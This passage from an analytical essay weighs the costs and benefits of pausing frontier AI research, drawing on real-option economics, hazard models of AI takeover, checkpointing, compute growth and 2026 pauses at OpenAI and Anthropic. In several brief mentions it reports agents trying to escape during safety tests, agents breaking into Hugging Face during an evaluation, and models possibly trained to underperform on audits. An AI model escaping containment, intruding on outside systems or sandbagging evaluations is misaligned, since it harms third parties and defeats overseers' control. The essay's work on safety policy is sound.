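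Recent option models of AI release leave out most of this harm because they value choices by their worth to the firm. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) distinguishes cheap, reversible "patches" to a product from costlier "pivots" that are harder to reverse, such as a switch to a new base model. A patch counts as reversible if the firm, or whoever takes it over, can cheaply change course, even though the patch may have effects on the world that nobody can undo. *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) models the decision to launch an AI system with general, human-like abilities. In this model, a firm that waits delays selling the system but continues the research. Waiting this way preserves the option to sell later but does not protect against harm the research itself might cause.

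The ability to pause is valuable even before anyone uses it. Carlsmith argues for "building the brakes", or securing the ability to restrain AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. In the example, a company that can pause gains 32.6 over one that has to decide at once. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that it will face a warning like the one in the example, it should be willing to spend up to 16.3 on brakes beforehand, provided they would work even when managers would rather not use them.

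### Irreversible losses on both sides

We have assumed so far that pausing causes a small, fixed loss, while continuing risks a large, permanent one. Environmental economists have found that the case for caution becomes much less clear when both choices involve irreversible losses. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, gives the example of a rule requiring coal-burning power plants to install scrubbers. The money spent on scrubbers can't be recovered even if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait for more evidence before making the rule. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, and some of their damage may be permanent, which is a reason to act before all the evidence is in. Pindyck calls the permanent damage that an early policy avoids a "sunk benefit".

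*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes the same tension between emitting less now to avoid lasting damage and spending less on pollution control now to avoid wasting the money. According to Pindyck, Kolstad found in a 1992 model that faster learning justified lower initial emissions, as long as the policy had no sunk cost. When part of the cost was sunk, uncertainty could justify either higher or lower initial emissions. *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014) describes two thresholds that guide policy in such cases, one environmental and one economic.

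Pindyck calculates how much a sunk cost should delay a policy when the damage from pollution is uncertain. In his simplest model, society can pay once to end emissions permanently. Uncertainty multiplies the damage needed to justify that payment by *γ*/(*γ* − 1), the same factor that determines how long McDonald and Siegel's firm should wait. With the figures used earlier, society should wait until the damage is twice what an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would require. The model supports the claim that a permanent ban on automated research needs stronger evidence than a temporary pause. Pindyck also cites a 1994 finding by Kolstad that temporary emission cuts were better than permanent ones.

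But the social cost of pollution in Pindyck's model drifts up and down gradually, so society can watch it rise and act when it reaches the threshold. Dangers from AI may come without warning. Pindyck mentions a model by Narain and Fisher in which a catastrophe strikes at random and becomes more likely as pollution builds up. He finds that this kind of uncertainty affects the timing of policy little, except by raising the effective discount rate. The reason to cut pollution in such a model is to make the catastrophe less likely. Similarly, if an AI disaster would come without warning, a company would gain little by pausing to look for one, but it might still gain by pausing to use its models less or make them safer.

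A pause in AI research also loses time that nobody can recover. In the example, the pause stops being worthwhile once the loss from pausing exceeds 37.6, however easily the company can restart. To judge a pause, the company has to weigh its own permanent loss against the permanent losses the world may suffer if the research continues.

An early pause can also rule out a later one, because it uses up part of the company's lead. Several pauses over weak warnings could leave the company unable to stop for a strong one without falling behind. According to a general condition in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, uncertainty favours the more flexible choice if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. A pause meets this condition when it preserves the choice that the new information would inform. It may not if the information takes a year to arrive and the company has used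 up its lead by then.

Sometimes the company can take a smaller step instead. In Tewari's model, a firm can adopt AI fully, run a limited pilot or wait. Full adoption has a sunk cost, but a firm that abandons a pilot loses only what the pilot cost. Tewari finds that a pilot is better than waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. OpenAI's smaller training runs in August 2026 were a similar step. Tewari, who works for a venture capital firm, leaves out competition and counts only the adopting firm's own losses, so his model fits a small training run as long as its failures stay inside the company. If an agent in the run can reach the internet, the losses can exceed what the run cost.

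### Would the same reasoning have delayed the industrial revolution?

Critics of pausing AI object that this kind of argument would justify too much. They say that every action is irreversible in some sense, and that large changes are harder to reverse than small ones. A rule to delay large changes to keep options open would have delayed the industrial revolution, along with much of the material, social and moral progress of the past. They distrust the rule because that delay would have been a mistake.

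Option theory supports delaying a large, irreversible change only if someone can delay it, expects to learn something useful in time, and would act on what they learned. In the eighteenth century, nobody had a test that would have shown within a few months or years whether factories and steam engines would do more good than harm. Even people who take the argument for delay seriously doubt that anyone then could have used the extra time. Without that prospect of learning, Bernanke's argument gives no reason to wait, and every year of delay would have kept people poor for longer.

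The good outcome of the industrial revolution also doesn't prove that caution would have been wrong beforehand. In the numerical example, the warning is false 92% of the time, so ignoring it would usually turn out better, but pausing is still the better decision given what the company knows when the warning arrives. To use the industrial revolution as an argument against a pause, critics would have to show that people at the time had good reason to expect the benefits and little chance of learning more by waiting.

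This reply answers the objection for only some pauses. It works for a company that stops a training run to find out whether its agents can escape, expects an answer within weeks and has decided what it will do in either case. It is much weaker for a pause meant to last until people understand AI better, with no particular question to answer. Some advocates of delay argue that a 2% better chance of an excellent future is worth far more than reaching it ten years sooner. They may be right about the stakes, but they still have to show how the extra ten years would improve the odds.

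## Does a pause produce the knowledge it waits for?

A company that pauses to learn something needs to get the answer during the pause. Sometimes it will, as when an outside reviewer finishes a report or staff finish reading the records of an incident. But some facts about a research agent can be learned only by running it, and some facts about the next model only by training it. If the pause stops that work, the company may wait for months without learning the answer.

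### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Arrow and Fisher's planners learn passively. They find out what wild land is worth as time goes by, whether or not they build on it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning". Under active learning, the information comes from development, so a planner who leaves the land alone may never get it.

Attanasi and Montesano (2011), in *The Value of Endogenous above Exogenous Information in Irreversible Environmental Decisions*, study planners who can learn in both ways. In one example, a developer wants to turn untouched land into a holiday village. Researchers can interview residents and possible visitors before construction starts. But building part of the village would show sooner how many tourists come and how residents like it, and the more the developer builds, the faster the developer learns this.

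Attanasi and Montesano find that active learning, in which building itself provides information, can be a reason to build less. A planner who expects to learn little by waiting may build on all the land at once. If building on part of it might settle the question, the planner has a reason to leave the rest alone until the result is known. Freeman (1984) considered the extreme case, in which any development, however small, reveals everything. The planner should then build either the whole village or the smallest piece that counts as a test. In the published version of their note, *Quasi-Option Value* (1987), Fisher and Hanemann attach quasi-option value to that smallest piece. The option worth protecting may therefore be a small trial, with the rest of the work on hold.

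Research projects depend even more on active learning. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) describes a project carried out in stages. Each stage costs money that can't be recovered and reveals part of what the finished project will be worth. The benefits come only at the end, but the sponsor can give up after any stage. If the sponsor had to commit to the whole project at the start, they should go ahead only if the expected benefit exceeded the expected cost. Since they can review the project after every stage and drop it if the news is bad, they should accept worse odds.

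How much worse depends on the uncertainty. Roberts and Weitzman assume that the possible benefits follow a normal distribution, whose standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the cost still to come. Let *C* be that remaining cost and *σ* the standard deviation. The lowest expected benefit at which the sponsor should continue is the number *μ* for which

*C* = the average of *Y* when *Y* is above *μ*,

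where *Y* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*. If finishing would cost 100 and the benefit is certain, the benefit must be at least 100. With a standard deviation of 125, the sponsor should continue even if the expected benefit is about zero. With a standard deviation of 200, they should continue even if it is −104, since a few more stages may reveal that the project is one of the very good ones.

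Uncertainty is a reason for this sponsor to continue, because it learns only by completing the next stage. McDonald and Siegel's firm had a reason to wait because it could learn by watching the value of its project rise and fall.

An AI company can't simply adopt the sponsor's rule, because a stage of its research, like Tewari's pilots, can do harm beyond the money spent on it. Roberts and Weitzman's oil example suggests a safer way to learn. Before building a rig, an oil company can run a seismographic test, which costs little and leaves the oil where it is. Testing a finished model in an isolated environment is similar, provided the isolation holds.

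In the earlier numerical example, pausing was worth 44.6 because the company could run its test during the pause. If the test works only while the research continues, pausing is worth 7, which is less than going on. Going on, and stopping if the test raises a flag, is still worth 21.6 when a late stop prevents half the harm. If a late stop prevents less than about a third of the harm, the company does better to ignore the flag, and going on is worth 12.

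A small trial would be better still. Suppose the company pauses the main work and runs a trial that gives the same test result but can cause only a tenth of the harm. It loses 5 from the delay and expects to lose another 8 from the trial, so this choice is worth 36.6. But small runs like OpenAI's in August 2026 may miss dangers that appear only at full scale.

### Which questions can a company answer while it waits?

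A company that sees signs of self-accelerating progress would want to know whether progress is really accelerating, whether its models are aligned (pursuing the goals their developers intend), and whether its safeguards would hold if the models are not aligned. A pause helps least with the first question.

Staff can study the past during a pause. METR used existing records and models to estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9. A company could also give the same small research tasks to staff with and without agents and compare the results. *How to pace the US frontier*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, recommends letting outside auditors see tests of companies' internal models. Companies might train models to underperform on such tests, but the forecasters think auditors could probably detect this, for instance by giving the models extra training on research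 tasks.

These methods measure what present models can do and how fast the company has moved so far. Whether the speed-up will reinforce itself depends on how quickly present models help produce the next ones, and a company that has stopped producing models gets no new evidence about that. If Anthropic had stopped all training in June 2026, METR would have had three fewer models to base its figure on, and the figure would have been less certain. So a company that pauses because its research seems to be accelerating should have some purpose other than finding out whether it is.

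Researchers can study some aspects of alignment by observing finished models, trying to provoke bad behaviour and looking for its causes, but it is uncertain how much this reveals about later models. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) argues that people working on precursors of artificial general intelligence (AGI) can develop theories and methods that seem likely to carry over, but can't test them on the eventual system because its design is still unknown.

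Even when the right system is available to test, passing safety tests is limited evidence that it is safe. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing catastrophe. If that risk stays fixed, a system would pass five tests in a row 59% of the time at a risk of 10%, 33% of the time at 20%, and about once in 3,000 attempts at 80%. Five passes can therefore help rule out a very dangerous system, but they do little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Waiting alone also doesn't produce new tests, because Bostrom assumes that developing an informative test is itself safety work. A new test becomes available each time that work has cut the risk by another 20%.

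Safeguards are the easiest to examine during a pause, because a company can attack them with the models it already has. In September 2026, OpenAI discovered previously unknown flaws in its safeguards by letting agents try to escape while training was paused. A company that switched off every agent would lose its best means of testing its defences. Even with such tests, it would not know whether those defences would stop a stronger model.

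### What a month's pause is worth

A pause can reduce danger even if it leaves all of these questions unanswered, as long as safety research continues. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates by how much, using a model of an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering, a point no company claimed to have reached in 2026, and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 50% of the compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

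The catastrophe in Gan's model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. He divides the danger into two parts, following a distinction Bostrom drew in 2014. *State hazard* is the danger per month of having and using a model of a given capability. *Step hazard* is the danger of advancing to a more capable model, per unit of capability gained. A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues because the company still has its current model. Developing the same models more slowly leaves the total step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard.

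Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces both kinds of danger:

danger per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*).

Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the danger. Gan sums the monthly danger over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a probability of 75% corresponds to an *H* of 1.386.

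Suppose the company pauses for a short time and afterwards develops the same models at the same pace as it otherwise would have. Call the danger that still lies ahead *A*, and the safety knowledge gained per month *m*. Each month of learning lowers all the later danger by roughly the fraction *m*, which saves *mA*. Meanwhile the company is exposed to the state hazard of its current model, after allowing for the protection it has already built up. Call this *w*. The value of a month's pause is therefore

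*v* = *mA* − *w*.

At the start of Gan's scenario, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.00235, so a month-long pause would reduce cumulative hazard by 0.117. A two-week pause would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73.5%.

The value of waiting falls as the research advances. The current model grows more dangerous, so *w* rises, while *A* shrinks because less danger remains. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the full-speed danger comes in the last three months. From month 15.9, pausing adds more danger than the new knowledge removes.

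What the company does with its compute during the pause matters as much as when it pauses:

| Use of compute during the pause | Speed of safety learning | Value of a month at the start | Month when pausing begins to add risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research keeps its usual 5% | Normal | 0.117 | 15.9 |
| Capability research's half goes to safety research | 2.16 times normal | 0.255 | 16.7 |
| Everything goes to customers | Half normal | 0.057 | 14.8 |

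Moving the research compute to safety gives safety research eleven times its usual share but only about doubles the speed of learning, because Gan assumes diminishing returns. The row for customers depends on another assumption, that half of the usual safety learning needs no dedicated compute and comes from sources such as watching models in use. This is the passive learning in his model. If none came that way, *m* would be zero in a pause that gave all compute to customers. By the formula above, such a pause would then add danger from the first day. (Gan notes that compute growth can change this result, because a company that waits has more compute when it resumes.)

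A pause at the start lowers the risk even if safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes, because the current model is still fairly safe and waiting adds little danger. With his figures for *A* and *w*, the pause helps as long as *m* is above about 0.0017, or 2% of the rate he assumes. But the benefit may be very small. If safety research were a tenth as productive as he assumes and the full-speed risk were still 75%, a month's pause would lower that risk by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

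Nobody has measured how productive safety research is at preventing catastrophe, so Gan infers this from two judgements by the AI Futures Project. It judged that full-speed development would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover and that regulation could reduce this to about 40%. The AI Futures Project offers both figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI would develop and how hard alignment is. Gan also mentions much lower estimates of the danger. Surveys of AI researchers gave medians between 5% and 10%, and a forecasting group put the risk of takeover by 2100 at 25%.

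The 40% figure was estimated for a regime in which outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government limits it, not for a pause. Gan treats this regime as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research at its usual share and no growth in compute, and calls this a modelling assumption. He then chooses the productivity that would make such a pause cut the risk from 75% to 40%.

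*v* depends heavily on these inputs. If the regulation were expected to reduce the risk only to 60%, the same method would value a month's pause at the start at about 0.048 instead of 0.117. If the full-speed risk were 10% and safety research were as productive as Gan assumes, the value would fall to about 0.009. The month when pausing begins to add risk would stay the same in that case, because *A* and *w* would shrink in proportion. Gan's result therefore helps show how the value of a pause changes over time, but a company can't use it to determine how much a month's pause would improve safety.

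### Early or late?

Under these assumptions, an early month is worth more than a later one. Gan then relaxes two of them. Safety research may become more productive as models improve, because researchers can study more advanced systems and get help from them. Early knowledge may also fade, as methods developed on one model stop working on its successors. He tests both changes with a 12-month pause in which the research compute goes to safety. Without a pause, the risk is 75% in every row.

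| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk after pausing at the start | Risk after pausing at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Rising productivity in safety research doesn't by itself justify delaying the pause. Capability stays low for most of the 18 months, so by the time safety research has become much more productive, the company already has a dangerous model and much of the danger has passed. A substantial delay helps only if early knowledge also fades, and even then it adds just three percentage points to the roughly 45-point improvement from pausing at the start. A company that expects to pause at the ideal moment but never does would lose far more than one that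 pauses too soon.

A limit on monthly danger can force the pause to come later. With the assumptions in the last row and a limit of 0.15 a month, Gan finds that a 12-month pause must start between months 13.5 and 15.8. Knowledge gained from an earlier pause would fade too much to protect the final models, and after month 15.8 the danger would already have exceeded the limit. The company would have just over two months to recognise that it should start the pause.

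Bostrom makes a stronger case for a late pause. He advises moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects a "safety windfall" once the system exists, because researchers can probe it, shape it and use it to speed up their own work. In his model, the fastest safety progress lasts weeks to months, followed by about a year of slower but still fast progress. By then researchers have solved the easier problems, and the remaining ones are hard enough to roughly offset the benefit of having the real system. The best pause in many of his scenarios therefore lasts from a few months to a few years.

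The AI Futures Project also wants most of the slowdown to come late, when going too fast is more dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with alignment. It criticises fixed limits on research compute because they add most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's risk figures, but in his basic scenario an early pause is better, because knowledge gained at the start protects every later model and the first model is still fairly safe to keep running.

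Bostrom and Gan also differ on what is lost by waiting. Bostrom asks what would be best for people alive today, many of whom will die of age or disease if advanced AI arrives too late to help them. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without AGI and 1,400 years after a successful launch. If an immediate launch carries a 20% risk of killing everyone and safety work cuts this risk by 1% a year, it is best under his formula to launch at once, because waiting lowers the risk too slowly. At 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months, and at 50% it is about two and a half years. At 90% it is only about 15 months, because the work soon removes most of the risk. Someone who gave weight to future generations would accept longer delays, since they too would lose everything in a catastrophe.

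Gan leaves out these deaths and counts only the risk of catastrophe. When he compares pauses on that basis, the safest choice is either no pause or the longest one that the company's lead allows. Each month of learning reduces the danger of staying paused at least as fast as it reduces the danger of going ahead, so a pause worth starting remains worth continuing. This doesn't show that the short pauses of 2026 should have been longer, because Gan assumes that safety research is as productive in the twelfth month of a pause as in the first, whereas Bostrom expects the easiest gains to come early.

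Bostrom and Gan disagree about how dangerous a powerful model is before the company releases it, and this is the hardest disagreement to settle. In Bostrom's models, the catastrophe happens at launch, so keeping the system inside the company for another month adds no AI catastrophe risk of its own, though he notes that the world may become more dangerous around that time. In Gan's model, holding a strong model is dangerous every month. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, which supports Gan's assumption. Bostrom's late pause requires researchers to run the system to study it, so the company would need containment that works against its strongest model before the most useful part of the pause could begin.

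Bostrom adds a political reason not to pause too early. If people decide that an early pause was pointless, they may refuse to pause again when it would help. But a company that saves its only pause for the end is assuming that it will learn much less from safety research today than later. It can partly test this assumption now by trying the previous model's safeguards on each new model and counting how many still work. If most do, knowledge gained in an early pause is likely to last, but if most fail, the company has a reason to save its time for later models.

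## What does the company lose while research stands still?

The earlier numerical example used an invented figure of 5 for the company's loss from a pause. The real loss depends on what the company can preserve when it stops. It can save a half-trained model almost perfectly, but only part of the work around the model, and it can't recover the time that passes during the pause.

### What a checkpoint saves

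A checkpoint is a copy of what engineers need to continue a training run. It holds the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. It also holds the running averages that determine how far to adjust each weight next, and a record of how much training data the run has used. Engineers load the checkpoint and continue the run from that point.

Large training runs need checkpoints because their hardware keeps failing. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 processors. Meta had planned only 47 of them. The other 419 came about once every three hours, mostly from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The computers still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and only three interruptions needed much manual work.

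A sudden failure destroys the work done since the last checkpoint. If the software saves once an hour, the loss averages half an hour of training. A planned pause loses less, because engineers can save a checkpoint just before they stop.

Reinforcement learning with tools is harder to pause. The model may be halfway through thousands of tasks, each in its own sandbox, and a checkpoint of the weights doesn't preserve those attempts. The sandboxes may also have changed by the time the run resumes. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) describes a move to offline environments. After such a move, a task that relied on live websites would need a substitute for them before the model could practise it again.

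Stopping a research agent can lose more work than stopping a training run. A long agent project consists of files, notes, running experiments and the text the model is working from. The files survive a stop, but running programs and temporary sandboxes may not. If the company withdraws the model, a person or another model has to take over from the files and may repeat failed attempts that the agent never wrote down. By mid-August, at least half of OpenAI's researchers were working with agents daily, so stopping all internal use would interrupt projects across much of the research staff.

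### Can idle computers pay for themselves?

A company that has reserved computing power still pays for it during a pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it rents 100,000 processors at $2 an hour each. Leaving them idle for two weeks would waste about $67 million.

The company can put its research machines to other work during a pause. The AI Futures Project names serving customers and safety research as the two main uses for compute freed from research. Serving customers brings in extra money only if they want more than the company already supplies. If customers in Gan's scenario also got the compute for capability research, they would have 2.1 times as much as usual. By his formula, the service would be worth only about 45% more to them, because each extra unit of compute is worth less than the last. A company that has been turning customers away could do better than this, while one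 that has to cut its prices to fill the machines would do worse.

Selling the capacity that research agents use would also replace little of their value. OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of it a day, at the prices outside customers pay. Over the ten working days of a two-week pause, that comes to a little over $6,000, which is probably less than the researcher's salary for those two weeks. Stopping training runs would free far more compute to sell, but engineers would have to prepare the machines for customers and then take them back, which may not be worth the trouble for a two-week pause.

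In 2026 the companies seem to have left little compute idle. Other models took up most of what OpenAI freed from Astra, and the agents that tested its defences in September also needed a lot of compute. Idle hardware was therefore probably a small part of what the companies lost in the pauses. But neither customer revenue nor safety research brings the next model closer to its original date.

### The costs OpenAI has stated

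OpenAI said in August that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not say how large the cost was or how long the delays were. The only figure it gave was for monitoring, which takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce output.

The monitoring uses a lot of compute because it works in layers. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text it produces at each step. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning in more detail and use more compute at each stage. As of August, OpenAI required this monitoring for all RL and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as one it calls Sol, and for any use of Astra with tools.

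OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026), but it did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors. The 20% therefore can't be converted into a share of the company's budget. In its later safety report on Astra, OpenAI says it also monitors customers' use of the model with tools, at "significant compute cost".

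Unlike the delay, this overhead continues after the restart. With a fixed amount of compute, a 20% overhead reduces the monitored work the company can do by 17%. In Gan's example, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. Roughly, then, if 40% of a company's research compute went to monitored inference, the overhead would slow its research by almost 4%, or about two weeks a year. If all of it did, the loss would be about a month a year. A company can therefore lose more research time to the safeguards it adds during a pause than to the pause itself.

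### How far behind is two weeks?

A common measure of AI progress is task length: how long a task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, a model can complete half the time. If task length doubles every *D* days and all progress stops for *d* days, the company ends up behind its own path by

1 − 2^(−*d*/*D*).

The table uses two doubling times, four months and the 89 days that METR estimated in January 2026 for progress since 2024.

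| Length of the stop | Behind its own path, doubling every four months | Behind its own path, doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 6% | 8% |
| 14 days | 8% | 10% |
| Six weeks | 21% | 28% |
| One year | 87% | 94% |

The delay in days stays the same after the restart, but the capability gap widens if progress speeds up. A 14-day delay would leave the company 15% behind if the doubling time later fell to two months, and 27% behind if it fell to one month. If a company pauses over signs of self-accelerating progress and those signs are right, the delay will leave it further behind in capability later than it appears to now.

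Even at a steady doubling time, the gap in task length grows when measured in hours. A company that would have had a model capable of 16-hour tasks has one capable of 14.8-hour tasks instead. Eight months later, its model can do 59-hour tasks instead of 64-hour tasks.

Few pauses stop all progress, so these figures are upper limits for most of them. In November 2026, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns mainly by predicting text. The company wanted to address safety and security concerns, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial", as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

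Smaller research projects continued during the pause. Amodei expects them to make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). If they made half the usual progress, the company would lose three weeks instead of six and end up about 11% behind, assuming a four-month doubling time.

The loss could be even smaller if Anthropic would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether this was the case, and whether the company had just finished pretraining some models. The three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October are consistent with this but don't confirm it. Outsiders would need the company's original schedule to tell how much of the six weeks it lost.

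Anthropic also introduced a narrower restriction, under which a new frontier model has to wait 14 days before it can help build its successor, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Researchers can presumably go on using the previous model in the meantime, so they lose only the extra progress the new one would have allowed. If the new model would make research 10% faster, they lose about 1.3 days of progress in a 14-day wait, and between 5 and 8 days in the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends. If it would double the speed of research, they lose a week in a 14-day wait. The company therefore loses the most progress when a new model speeds research up sharply, which is the situation the wait is meant for.

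### Catching up with more compute

A company that restarts late may have more compute than it had when it stopped. Gan works out what this is worth. Let *K*(*u*) be the company's total compute *u* months after the original start, *x* the share it would have used for capability research, and *G* the monthly growth rate of compute. If the company starts *τ* months late and reduces the share to *x*e^(−*Gτ*), then

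*x*e^(−*Gτ*) × *K*(*τ* + *u*) = *x* × *K*(*u*).

Gan's "replay identity" sets the late company's research compute at each stage equal to what it would have had at the same stage without the delay. If compute doubles every six months, it quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late can follow its original path with one eighth of its compute instead of one half. That frees three eighths for safety research or customers, but the company still reaches every model a year late.

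The company has to keep more of its compute on research to arrive sooner. The table uses Gan's equations for an 18-month path that begins with the pause, with the same relation between compute and speed as before.

| Length of the pause | Research share needed to follow the old path late | Delay after 18 months if research keeps its usual 50% | Research share needed to finish on the original date |
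|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 47% | 5 days | 51.5% |
| Six weeks | 43% | 15 days | 55% |
| One year | 12.5% | 5 months | More than 100% |

On these assumptions, a company can fully make up an early two-week pause by moving 1.5% of its compute from customers to research for the rest of the period. It can't make up a year-long pause, however it divides its compute. If the two-week pause comes just before the end of the path, the company has no time to recover and finishes two weeks late.

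These results depend on compute growing during the pause. If the growth stops too, the company restarts with the same compute as before and, at a research share of 50%, is late by the full length of the pause. A pause of a few weeks is unlikely to affect computers the company has already ordered, but a year-long pause might slow the growth, because the company pays for new computers out of revenue and investors' money, and both may shrink if it has no new models to offer.

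A company that uses its larger stock of compute to catch up will also move faster than before. With the usual half of its compute on research, it would restart at twice its old speed after a year's pause, but less than 3% faster after two weeks. Other preparations could increase the speedup. The AI Futures Project warns that during a pause companies might generate training data for later use, and that people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

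In Gan's model, moving faster adds no step hazard, but safety researchers would have less time with each new model before the next one arrived. A company can avoid this by following its old path at the old pace, but then it can't recover the time lost to the pause.

Gan also estimates what customers lose if a company waits and then replays. In the version with the smallest loss, the company gives all its compute to safety research for 7.5 months, and customers lose 4.1% of the value they would have received over five years. The loss is this small because most of the five-year value comes in the later years, when the company has much more compute and better models. In a stricter version, meant for a world where safety research is less productive, customers lose 13% of the five-year value, including all the value from the first two years. A company that has to pay for its computers every month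 may not survive long enough to collect the later value.

### Do teams forget?

A checkpoint also doesn't save what people know about the work, such as which experiments failed or why someone chose an odd setting. No published study measures how quickly an AI laboratory loses this knowledge, but there is evidence from other kinds of work.

In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) studied how many hours of labour Lockheed needed to build each L-1011, a wide-body airliner produced in the 1970s and early 1980s. Aircraft makers usually need fewer hours for each aircraft as they gain experience. But when Lockheed cut production in the mid-1970s, the hours per aircraft rose again. Benkard estimated that the company lost about 4% of its accumulated experience each month, or 39% a year, unless new production replaced it.

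At that rate, a team would lose about 2% of its experience in a two-week stop and between 5% and 6% in a six-week stop. The effect on output would be smaller. If a team needs a fifth fewer hours whenever its experience doubles, losing 2% of its experience adds about 0.6% to the hours it needs, and losing 5.5% adds about 1.8%. These effects would be hard to notice next to the delay itself.

Lockheed laid off workers when it cut production, whereas AI companies kept their staff during the 2026 pauses. Scientists can lose work and income when their funding stops. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt, Perlman and colleagues (2024) studied American laboratories that depended on a single large grant from the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. They used tax and earnings records to compare staff whose grant was interrupted for more than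 30 days with staff whose funding continued, before and after the gap. An interruption raised the chance that someone was no longer working in the United States by three percentage points, or 40%. About half of those people appear to have left the country for good. Among those still working in the United States, interrupted staff earned 20% less than their peers.

This is good evidence that a short funding gap can permanently damage a research team, but poor evidence about a pause at an AI company. The damage comes from people losing their jobs, and researchers still get paid during a pause. The comparison would be much closer if a company used a long pause to cut its research staff.

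Reassigning people is partly reversible. During its pretraining delay, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 other employees, UA.News reports. They still work for Anthropic and can answer questions from their old teams, but if they stay in their new jobs, restarting the run won't bring those teams back. The reassignment may also be the delay's most useful effect for safety.

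### Why stopping and restarting have different thresholds

If restarting cost nothing, a company could stop its research whenever the expected harm exceeded the benefit and restart as soon as the balance changed. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, shows how a restart cost changes this, using the example of a firm whose revenue rises and falls unpredictably. The firm pays a fixed sum each time it opens and can't recover it if it closes.

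In his main example, a firm costs 1 a year to run and 4 to open. The interest rate is 2.5%, and revenue has no trend but fluctuates with a standard deviation of 10% a year. The total cost, including interest on the opening cost, is 1.10 a year. But the firm should not open until revenue reaches about 1.47, because revenue may soon fall again. Once open, it should not close until revenue drops to about 0.77. It accepts losses for a while to avoid paying the opening cost again if revenue recovers. Between 0.77 and 1.47, the firm should stay as it is, whether open or closed. Economists call this *hysteresis*, meaning that the right decision depends on what the firm was doing before.

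Even a small restart cost separates the two thresholds. If reopening costs as much as two weeks of operation, the same equations give thresholds of about 1.07 for opening and 0.94 for closing.

*When Are Real Options Exercised?* (Moel and Tufano, 2002) looked for this pattern in the yearly decisions to open and close 285 North American gold mines between 1988 and 1997. Gold prices and the mines' own costs helped explain the decisions, as the theory predicts, and there was strong evidence of hysteresis. Conditions elsewhere in the company that owned a mine also mattered, which the simple theory does not predict. The study observed real decisions by many firms, but mine owners can look up the price of gold every day, while managers of an AI company have no such figure for the danger of their research.

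An AI company can weigh a research project's value against the expense of running it and the harm it might do, much as another business weighs revenue against running costs. Some of the projects OpenAI stopped may have been worth continuing but not worth the extra work of moving them to more secure systems. A pause could end such projects for good even if nobody found anything wrong with them.

The effort of restarting research also weakens the case for pausing early. A manager who knows that restarting will take weeks of engineering should wait for a stronger warning before stopping. Once the company has stopped, that effort also means it needs more reassurance to restart than it needed to keep going. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless restarted most of their work within weeks, so they evidently thought the research was worth far more than the effort of restarting it.

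A company can make restarting easier by preparing before it needs to pause. It can build secure environments, keep its most important projects ready to run in them, and have agents record their progress regularly. OpenAI did much of the work on its environments after it had stopped, so every week of engineering added to the delay.

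## How far do rivals catch up?

While a company pauses, its rivals can keep working and reduce its lead. If a pause of *d* days stops a share *s* of the company's progress and a rival carries on as before, the lead shrinks by *s* × *d* days. For example, a two-week pause that stops half of the company's progress shortens its lead by a week. To rebuild the lead, the company has to move faster than the rival after restarting.

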